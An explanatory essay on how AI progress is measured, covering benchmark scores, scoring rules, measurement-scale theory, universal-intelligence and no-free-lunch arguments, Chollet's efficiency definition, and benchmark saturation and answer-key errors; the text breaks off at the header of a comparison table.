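# Measuring progress in AI: fixed metrics and framework-relative evaluation

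## What a score on an AI test measures

Companies, researchers and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by their scores on tests. A *benchmark* consists of a fixed set of tasks, a procedure for running them, and a *metric*, which is a rule that turns the system's outputs into a number, such as the share of correct answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters fit trend lines to these scores.

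People who track the field disagree about which conclusions these scores can support. On the *fixed-metric view*, one unchanging measure can track AI capability across models and years. On the *framework-relative view*, a score has meaning only relative to the tasks, software, point of comparison and scoring rule that produced it, so applying it to another setup requires further argument. Several positions lie in between. All of them have to account for the many parts of the procedure that produces a score.

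### The parts of one score

SWE-bench Verified tests programming. Each task is a real problem report from a popular open-source Python project, and the AI system has to fix the problem by changing the project's code. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, a solution passes only if it makes the failing software tests succeed and breaks none that already worked. Language models' scores under this rule rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

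The 80% score depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, writes a score as a function, f(model, settings, harness, scoring), in which changing any of the four inputs changes the output. The score also depends on a fifth input, the tasks.

The model is a neural network that developers train in two stages. During *pretraining* it learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text, one small piece at a time. *Post-training* then shapes how the model uses what it learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that new capabilities arise in pretraining and that later techniques mostly draw them out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives post-training more credit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that models learn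 in that stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Developers test a pretrained model on *held-out data*, which is text they kept out of training, so that the model cannot do well by repeating what it memorized. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

The tester chooses settings that control how the trained model runs, such as how random its word choices are and how much text it can use for reasoning before it answers. Companies often offer one model at several reasoning levels, and a table that lists only the model's name doesn't show which level produced the score.

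A *harness* is the software around the model during the test. A language model by itself only takes in text or images and puts out text. The harness gives it instructions, carries out its requests to open a file or run a program, and returns the results. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes the official SWE-bench harness as so primitive compared with commercial coding tools that the benchmark understates what current models can do. Anthropic makes the more general point that testing an agent, a system that takes many steps in a row and adapts as it goes, means testing the harness and the model together.

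A score depends on which tasks the test's makers chose. SWE-bench Verified uses problem reports from public Python projects, leaving out those that were too vague or whose software environment did not work. Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, includes jobs such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage on both. Small flaws in a task also affect the score. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grading software checked one particular place, so an agent could do the job properly and still fail.

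The scoring rule can change a score without any change in the system's behavior. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three independent tries. It scores 75% if the rule is the average success rate, about 42% (0.75³) if all three tries must succeed, and about 98% (1 − 0.25³) if one success is enough. The 42% figure is the one that matters for a product whose customers expect it to work every time, while the 98% figure matters more to a programmer who can throw away the bad attempts.

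A scoring rule can also miss its purpose. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing the criterion (the quality a tester cares about) with the metric that stands in for it.

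Many scores also need a *baseline*, or reference point. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the 10th percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 in the 90th. A percentile is a rank among human test-takers, so the same answers would earn a lower percentile against a stronger group.

The *evaluation framework* is everything that determines a score besides the model: the tasks, harness, settings, baseline, scoring rule and method of aggregation, which combines many results into one figure. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* bets that small changes to each part would completely rearrange the top five models on most benchmarks. That is a guess, and testing it takes experiments that hold the model constant and vary the framework.

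### Order, differences and ratios

Even if every model faces the same framework, it is unclear whether it is meaningful to rank, subtract or divide the resulting scores. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which of these operations they allow, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his classification to AI.

An *ordinal scale* gives only order. Cold, mild, warm and hot form an ordinal scale for temperature. Hot is warmer than mild, but we can't compare the step from cold to mild with the step from warm to hot. An *interval scale* also gives meaningful differences. Celsius is an interval scale, since the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68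 is not twice 50. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so it also gives meaningful multiples. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

The type of scale depends on which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing function does. On an interval scale, only changes of the form ax + b with a > 0 do, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (1.8x + 32). On a ratio scale, only multiplication by a positive number does, such as converting meters to feet. A claim about the quantity makes sense only if it stays true under every change the scale permits. Saying that model A is better than model B therefore requires at least an ordinal scale, saying that progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, and saying that A is twice as capable as B requires a ratio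 scale.

As a measure of knowledge, exam marks can safely be used to rank students, but for little more. A student with 80 marks does not necessarily know twice as much as a student with 40, because a mark of zero does not mean zero knowledge. On an easier paper, the weakest candidate would have scored something. Equal gains in marks may also represent different amounts of learning. If the last few questions are very hard, going from 85 to 95 may take more learning than going from 40 to 50. Benchmark percentages have the same limits. Models that score 80% on SWE-bench Verified solve twice as many of its tasks as earlier models that scored 40%, but they are not necessarily twice as good at programming.

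The choice of scale can change whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 75% and 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The gains are 25 points and then 15, so progress appears to slow. Expressed as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, the same results are 1, 3 and 9. The gains are then 2 and 6, so progress appears to accelerate. On the logarithm of the odds, which statisticians often use, the two gains are equal. All three scales rank the models identically, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. Anyone who says progress is speeding up or slowing down needs a separate reason to think that equal steps on the chosen scale are equal steps in ability.

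Thin data can cause the same uncertainty, even on a scale with a true zero, such as hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a case from METR, a research group that rates models by how long human programmers need for the tasks the models can complete. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. But the new model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but by an unknown amount, and that the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artifact.

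Perrier notes that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, so there may be no single ranking from less to more capable. Suppose model A scores 90% in programming and 50% in translation, while model B scores 60% and 70%. A plain average puts A ahead, 70 to 65. If translation counts three times as much as programming, B leads 67.5 to 60.

### Four positions

The most ambitious approach is to define a measure of capability before choosing any tasks, which some theorists have tried to do mathematically. Pachocki's practical version is to track how well a pretrained model predicts held-out data. He argues that by the time of GPT-4, older benchmarks were largely useless for telling models apart, while prediction error kept falling and new abilities kept appearing as it fell. He concedes that prediction error corresponds to no task anyone cares about and that it misses the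 large gains models get from reasoning step by step. It also depends on the choice of held-out text.

A second group accepts that every test is partial and tries to infer one underlying ability from many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks of different difficulty into one long series of capability estimates. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its single index of model capability. The paper's estimates rise in a straight line over time, although the statistical model uses no data on dates or computing power. This is some evidence for a common quantity behind the tests, but it is weaker than it looks, because whether a trend is straight depends on the scale, as the example with odds shows.

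Defenders of the framework-relative view doubt that the common quantity exists apart from the ways of measuring it. For Perrier, what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues from practice that how much anyone can learn from a score depends on the benchmark's age, how much of it has appeared in training data, and its mix of easy and hard items. Neither work treats scores as worthless, and Perrier wants a formal theory of measurement partly to make results comparable. The extreme version of the view, that no comparison across frameworks is ever sound, seems too strong. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and we can rank it below models that solve open problems in mathematics without a shared harness. The framework matters most when the gaps between models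 are small, as they usually are when companies compete for first place.

A fourth proposal still aims to measure ability, but not with a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much a task demands of each of several abilities, so that every model can be given a profile. It aims for ratio scales, on which zero means no demand at all. The ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the paper acknowledges that people and language models find it hard to make finer distinctions with a single rubric. The step from 1 to 2 is meant to equal the step from 4 to 5, but this can't be confirmed from the ratings alone.

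A fixed measure can be sound even though people have to agree on it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many ordinary scales rest on consensus, with reference points such as freezing and boiling water, and finds no objection in principle to doing the same for cognitive abilities. Temperature is still not a matter of opinion, because different kinds of thermometer, once calibrated at the same points, give nearly the same reading for the same bath of water. Much of the dispute is about whether different tests of AI agree in that way.

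### Forecasts and limits

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that equal steps on the vertical axis represent equal steps in ability. If scores only rank models, the forecaster can predict that next year's best model will be better than this year's, but not by how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using its method to detect rapid acceleration, for instance if AI systems begin to automate AI research. That use depends on the intervals on its scale being meaningful.

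Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes safety frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about building or releasing a model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, observed in a request for research proposals that such if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. A limit on AI development only requires a score that puts models in the right order, since the question is whether a model falls above or below the limit, but the order has to hold across companies with different harnesses, data and settings. If the limit is based on a benchmark, the same model may fall below it with a weak harness and above it with a better one. If it is based on pretraining alone, a model can become much more capable in post-training without moving closer to the limit. Both problems now matter in practice.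 In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits based on prediction error and other measurements, and in December Kaplan replied that prediction error has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The evidence on these questions includes mathematical theory, histories of benchmark scores, experiments that run one model under several frameworks, and audits of the benchmarks. Researchers have also built statistical indices and ability profiles, and have timed humans on the tasks given to machines. They can check benchmark results against developers' training figures and results from real work.

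## Theory: can intelligence be defined without choosing tasks?

A benchmark contains only the tasks its makers chose, so a different choice could produce a different ranking. One response is to define intelligence over every possible task. If that worked, the fixed-metric view would have a firm foundation, even if everyday benchmarks only approximated the ideal. Theorists have seriously attempted this, and others have worked out where it fails.

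### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed expert definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of that phrase a mathematical form.

An *agent* and an *environment* take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent learns this over several rounds and changes its guess. Chess or an exam can be described the same way, because the rule for giving rewards sets the goal.

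The agent's success in one environment, V, is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Without that limit, they would have to choose a number for how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later, and the definition would depend on that choice.

The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Preferring the simpler rule is part of what we call intelligence, so the measure should reward it.

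They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A very short program can produce a string of a trillion zeros, while a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. An environment with complexity K gets weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all computable environments.

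The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest among those that are not trying to fail. An agent that keeps a table of which actions paid off scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous step scores higher still. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below the agent that only keeps a table, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every program that could explain what it has seen so far, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

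No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it to that of a random sequence. Mathematicians can define a random sequence exactly but have no complete test for one, so they use partial tests and keep the definition. Similarly, a tester could generate random environments, run an agent in each and weight the results. This argument seems right, since a definition that we can only approximate may still be the correct target, provided that a single correct target exists.

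### The choice of reference machine

The formula doesn't list tasks, but it does depend on the choice of a reference machine, because it weights each environment by the length of the shortest program for it on that machine. Suppose agent p earns 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, agent q does the reverse, and both earn 0 everywhere else. If the shortest programs for A and B are 2 and 5 bits long, the weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031, so p counts as eight times as intelligent as q. On another machine, where B takes 2 bits and A takes 5, q counts as eight times as intelligent as p, though neither agent has changed. A programming language with a short command for B and none for A is enough to reverse the ranking.

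The usual defense is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if given a translation program. For any object, the values of K on two machines differ by at most about the length of the longer of the two translation programs between them. This makes K a good measure for large objects. If the shortest program for a file has 10 million bits, a translation program of 10,000 bits changes the total by at most about 0.1%. Changing the machine also adds at most a constant number of errors when an ideal predictor of this kind works through an endless sequence, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

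The theorem is much less useful for ranking agents. A difference of c bits in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c. In the example, 3 bits gave a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the result. With c = 100, the factor could exceed 10^30. The constant also matters most for the shortest programs, which carry the most weight. The weights sum to at most 1, so for any margin of error, a finite list of environments determines an agent's score to within that margin. Universal intelligence therefore resembles an ordinary benchmark with a very long tail of tasks that hardly affect the score, and which tasks have most of the effect depends on the choice of machine.

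Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is a *dogmatic prior*. A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen any data. For any computable rule of behavior, such as doing nothing, they define an environment that acts exactly like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They give this environment a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number of their choosing. With ε = 0.1, the prior odds are ten to one that breaking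 the rule ends all reward. An AIXI agent with this prior therefore expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, of the maximum reward from breaking the rule. If it expects more than 0.1 of the maximum from following the rule, it follows the rule.

More experience doesn't help, because while the agent obeys the rule, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, and the odds stay at ten to one. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent rewarded for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the rule gets only every third bit right, the agent keeps getting one third right, which is worse than random guessing.

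Under the original weights, this version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also keep the agent fixed and change the weights. Suppose nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which ordinary AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, although it is by definition the most intelligent agent under its own weights. Conversely, any computable behavior, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that, for any environment, some reference machine makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its result there.

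It is hard to write down a rule that excludes these machines, even if they seem absurd and nobody would choose them. We could require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to settle the matter by letting machines simulate one another at random and looking for the long-run share of each, but no stable distribution exists. We could still adopt a convention, such as using the machine with the fewest states. People can check that different kinds of thermometer agree, but it is a conjecture that simple reference machines would agree about real AI systems, and nobody can check it directly because K is uncomputable.

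Researchers can fix the agent more easily than the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a problem for AIXI and reports that added exploration reduces the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. An agent that explores enough will eventually break the dogmatic rule and find out what happens. But its intelligence score is still a weighted sum, and the weights depend on which machine is chosen.

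One agent is better than another under every set of positive weights if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another in this sense when all computable environments count. If two agents behave differently, they at some point take different actions after the same history. One environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's action and nothing after the second's, and another does the reverse, so each agent does better somewhere. Agents can therefore be ranked without weights only after somebody excludes some environments. The exclusion can be very loose, which is why we can still rank GPT-2 below current models.

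### No free lunch

David Wolpert had already reached a similar conclusion about learning algorithms in the 1990s with his *no-free-lunch theorems*, which he restates in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). A learning algorithm takes examples, each an input with its correct output, and guesses the function that connects inputs to outputs. If every possible function is equally likely to be the true one, any two algorithms have the same expected share of wrong answers on inputs that were not among the examples, whatever the examples were. A parallel theorem covers algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem.

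Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with an example in which you predict, on each of three mornings, whether your oatmeal will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method needs one guess for each of seven situations (no days seen, two possible first days, four possible pairs of days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Each method gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one, so its average error over the eight histories is ½.

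The example shows how the proof works. After two tasty mornings, the histories "tasty, tasty, tasty" and "tasty, tasty, not" remain, and they are equally likely, so the first two mornings give no information about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the popular reading that all algorithms are equally good, because treating all histories as equally likely already assumes that learning is impossible.

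Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem in the same way, because the weights in universal intelligence favor simple environments. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs gives another function in the set. They argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps gives noise, unlike the terrain in which people search for peaks.

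*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that real data are far more compressible than random data. A program has less than a one in 500,000 chance of shortening a random string by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels of image collections and tables, and saved far more space than chance would explain. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, with mathematical guarantees on their error for new cases. Among language models, GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate. This preference was stronger in larger versions and was present even in untrained networks with random settings.

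This is good evidence that real problems share structure and that one learner can do well on many of them. The reference-machine problem does not undermine this evidence, because the savings grow with the amount of data while the translation constant stays fixed, by the invariance theorem.

Wolpert answers the general argument that the world is not uniform by noting that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. Knowing that the distribution is uneven doesn't show which algorithm matches it. His example is *cross-validation*, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on data they have not seen and keeping the best. Averaged over all possible functions, a scientist who keeps the worst algorithm does as well as one who keeps the best. Wolpert agrees that nearly everyone would still trust the scientist who keeps the best, but he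 points out that this trust expresses an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. Goldblum and colleagues go further and measure how the distribution is uneven, but they do so on datasets that people thought worth collecting.

The fixed-metric view is therefore more plausible than the theorem alone would suggest. Shared structure explains how a single general ability could exist and why one model might do well on many tests, but it does not determine how much each test should count. Programming and translation, for example, are both highly structured, so a preference for structure gives no reason to weight one above the other.

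A judgment can also depend on an assumption without being arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a stated set of candidate explanations. Learning theorists can then prove that an algorithm does nearly as well as the best candidate in whatever set the user supplies. For every set, choosing the candidate with the fewest errors is better than choosing the one with the most. The guarantee is relative to the model but still objective. Defenders of the framework-relative view could make the same argument about a test score with a stated framework.

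### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, builds the dependence into his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing the solution into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, yet within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Even a simple program that looks up the most similar past situation in a table could master any video game, given unlimited examples.

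Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some *scope* of tasks, taking account of three quantities. He measures each against the shortest program that solves the task.

*Priors* are the share of that solution already supplied by the system's starting state. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training, summed over the steps. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing when you have both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line, where −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the test point −0.1 is "true", that rule fails, but copying the label of the nearest known point succeeds. The task has some generalization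 difficulty because the simplest rule that fits the training points is not enough.

For each task, the formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. It takes the expected value of this ratio over the possible courses of training, counting zero for any course that fails to bring the system up to the required skill. It then multiplies the result by the required skill and by the value placed on the task, and averages over all tasks in the scope.

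Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, so a test of final skill would rate them equally. The task's shortest solution has 1,000 bits. Each system's starting state supplies 200 of them, so priors are 0.2, and generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. One system needs 300 bits of relevant information in training and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other learns slowly, needs some of the same information repeated, and uses 800 bits, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

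Chollet and Legg disagree most sharply about an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could be highly intelligent, because it succeeds in many environments, regardless of how it does so. Chollet's formula gives it a score close to zero, because a table that contains every solution from the start faces almost no generalization difficulty. Measuring the table further would not settle which definition is right. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes the middle position that efficient learning is plainly one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably covers more.

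The formula is also hard to apply to a language model, because the user must decide what counts as the system. If the system is the untrained network with its training procedure, then priors are small and experience includes all of pretraining. If it is the finished network, which picks up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, then experience is small, priors are large, and much less of the solution remains to be found. Both descriptions are reasonable, and they would generally give different scores. The user must also supply task values that make skill in one task comparable with skill in another, whereas Legg and Hutter tried to derive such weights from simplicity.

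### Human knowledge as the reference

Chollet calls the value function the subjective frame of reference of his definition. He says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is not the one true definition. He defends a particular choice of frame, based on human tasks and the knowledge that humans are born with.

Chollet starts from the no free lunch theorem. Every learner needs assumptions, so no intelligence, including ours, is general in an absolute sense. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a battery of tests would show a general factor, but that factor would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are bad at finding the longest route and can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions.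 Chollet argues that since every measure of intelligence has some scope, we should use the scope we understand and care about. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale.

A fair comparison then requires that both systems can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill, and begin with similar knowledge. Chollet bases that starting knowledge on the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which credits infants with basic notions of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and geometry. His benchmark ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of colored grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. Models' scores on ARC and its successors have since risen steeply. Those scores measure skill, and applying Chollet's formula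 would also require an account of the priors and practice behind it.

Legg and Hutter argue against using humans as the reference because AI systems may have senses, speeds and abilities unlike ours. An IQ score is a rank within a human population, and a population of machines changes with every new release. A human scale also gives us no way to compare systems that go beyond it. Chollet's comparison requires a level of skill that both humans and machines can reach, so it excludes tasks that no person has ever done.

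The more basic objection is that human priors are only one framework among many, and a test-maker who chose dolphins, or a pharmaceutical laboratory, could make the same argument. This is correct, and Chollet more or less says so, but it matters less than it seems to because most people who ask about AI progress want to know what these systems can do in human affairs. That gives them a reason to choose the human framework, which they don't have for choosing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula. The main difficulty is that the human framework is vague. Psychologists have not settled the list of innate human knowledge, as Chollet acknowledges, and "human-relevant tasks" covers chess, nursing and tax law without specifying how much each should count.

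### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping intelligence from evaluation. They separate three assumptions that people often hold together. *Generality* is the aim that a system should do well across many tasks, *stability* is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and *realism* is the belief that a real inner capacity called intelligence produces the results. They argue that evaluation needs only generality. As evidence, they show that ARC ranks models quite differently from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and from three practical benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat ARC as a summary of all abilities, though popularity votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness.

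Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which describes how often each kind of task comes up. If Q draws task A 80% of the time and task B 20% of the time, an agent that can do only A scores 0.8 and an agent that can do only B scores 0.2. Reversing the proportions reverses the ranking, just as changing the reference machine did. They say that evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, not a permanent core set. This is a practical advantage because tasks go out of date, but a sample can be representative only of some distribution, so evaluators still have to choose Q.

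Their thought experiment has the same gap. Three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The one who fixes the task set in advance trains hers only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The one who pursues generality trains for all three and succeeds. The results differ because the first engineer left polo off her list.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can change with the sampling of tasks, so they order tasks by difficulty, plot the share that the model solves at each level, and measure how widely its successes are spread. They take a small spread as a sign of generality and define generality as one divided by the spread. This can rate a stronger model as less general. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above, and another solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above, the second model's successes have a larger spread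 (about 0.82 against 0.29), and its generality is roughly a third of the first's. A better version would measure how abruptly success falls off, which would rate both models as equally consistent, and would use a separate number to record how far each one gets.

Even a repaired version needs a difficulty scale. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person to do in their head and trivial for a calculator, so the ranking of tasks by difficulty depends on whose effort we count. The curve can also move when the mix of tasks at a given difficulty changes. If tasks A and B are equally hard, an agent that can do only A scores 80% when A makes up 80% of the tasks at that difficulty and 20% when A makes up 20%.

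The mathematical support is also weaker than Dhar and colleagues suggest. They state that when a model is tested on n tasks with m questions each, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But their proof uses a bound with two terms, one that shrinks with the number of questions per task and one that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and the final result drops the second term without justification. With 100 tasks and 10,000 questions in each, 1/√(nm) is 0.001, while 1/√n is 0.1, a hundred times larger. Adding questions gives a better estimate of how a model does on those 100 tasks, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only 100 tasks.

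Their case against realism is stronger. Even if a single inner capacity determines performance on every task, the expected score over Q is unchanged, so evaluators who only want an average don't need to assume that capacity exists. But a common cause would give them a reason to expect good results on kinds of task that nobody has sampled. Whether such a cause exists can be studied by measuring how results on different tests correlate.

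In the meantime, an evaluator can report how much a ranking depends on Q. In the earlier example, model A scored 90% in programming and 50% in translation, while model B scored 60% and 70%. A leads when programming makes up more than 40% of the work, and B leads below that. Calculating this threshold doesn't require deciding on the right mix, and readers who know their own mix can apply it directly.

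## Score histories: how benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Good models eventually solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks because it has only a few hundred or a few thousand, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers infinitely many environments. Several well-known benchmarks have saturated, some within two years of their release.

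### Floor, middle and ceiling

Suppose that all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, and that each new model has twice the previous model's odds of solving one. Starting from odds of 1 to 64, the scores run 1.5%, 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and 98.5%. The step from 50% to 67% adds 17 points, while the first and last steps add about 1.5 each. Someone who watched only the score would see slow progress, then fast, then slow again, even though the odds doubled at every step.

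Near a benchmark's floor, models get nearly the same score even if some are much weaker than others. The floor is not always zero, since random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average. Test-makers can widen the range of ability a benchmark measures by mixing easy and hard tasks, but then fewer tasks help distinguish any two similar models.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, are close to the maximum. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models with scores from 92.6% to 96.0%, a gap of about seven questions. If we treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool, a model at 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so these scores can't show which of the six is best. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test on the same page, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% and OpenAI's previous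 leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 22.4%, while on GPQA Diamond they are 1.4 points apart.

### Wrong answers in the key

Test-makers sometimes mark a wrong answer as the right one. If they do so on 5% of the questions, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%.

MMLU, a test of about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 school and professional subjects, is the best-known case. In 2024 a group led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh rechecked 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.5% of the test contains errors. If a model that knows its subjects loses all of those points, the ceiling is about 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 93% in 2025, so it may have been nearly perfect on the sound questions. This ceiling is rough, because some of the errors are only unclear wording, and a good model can often pick the expected answer anyway. A score well above the ceiling would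 be suspicious, since a model can earn it only by repeating mistakes in the answer key, most likely after seeing the answers in training.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of about 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in many fields, probably has a larger problem with wrong official answers in some subjects. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked. Nobody knows the highest achievable score on the whole exam, so we can't say how close today's best score of 65% is to it.

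### Comparing gains

Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test of 100 questions, and another improves from 90% to 95%. The first gained twice as many points, but it removed a fifth of its errors, while the second removed half. The first model's odds of a correct answer rose from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5, and the second's rose from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2.1. If four answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, so the second model went from six avoidable errors to one, a reduction of five sixths.

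The scores alone give no reason to prefer one of these calculations, but a buyer can choose one to suit a particular purpose. Ten more correct answers may be worth more than five if people will check every answer anyway, but the error rate matters more if they hope to stop checking.

### Six tests since 2020

The table gives an early score and the latest available score for six tests.

| Test | Early score | Latest score | Time between |
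|---|---|---|---|
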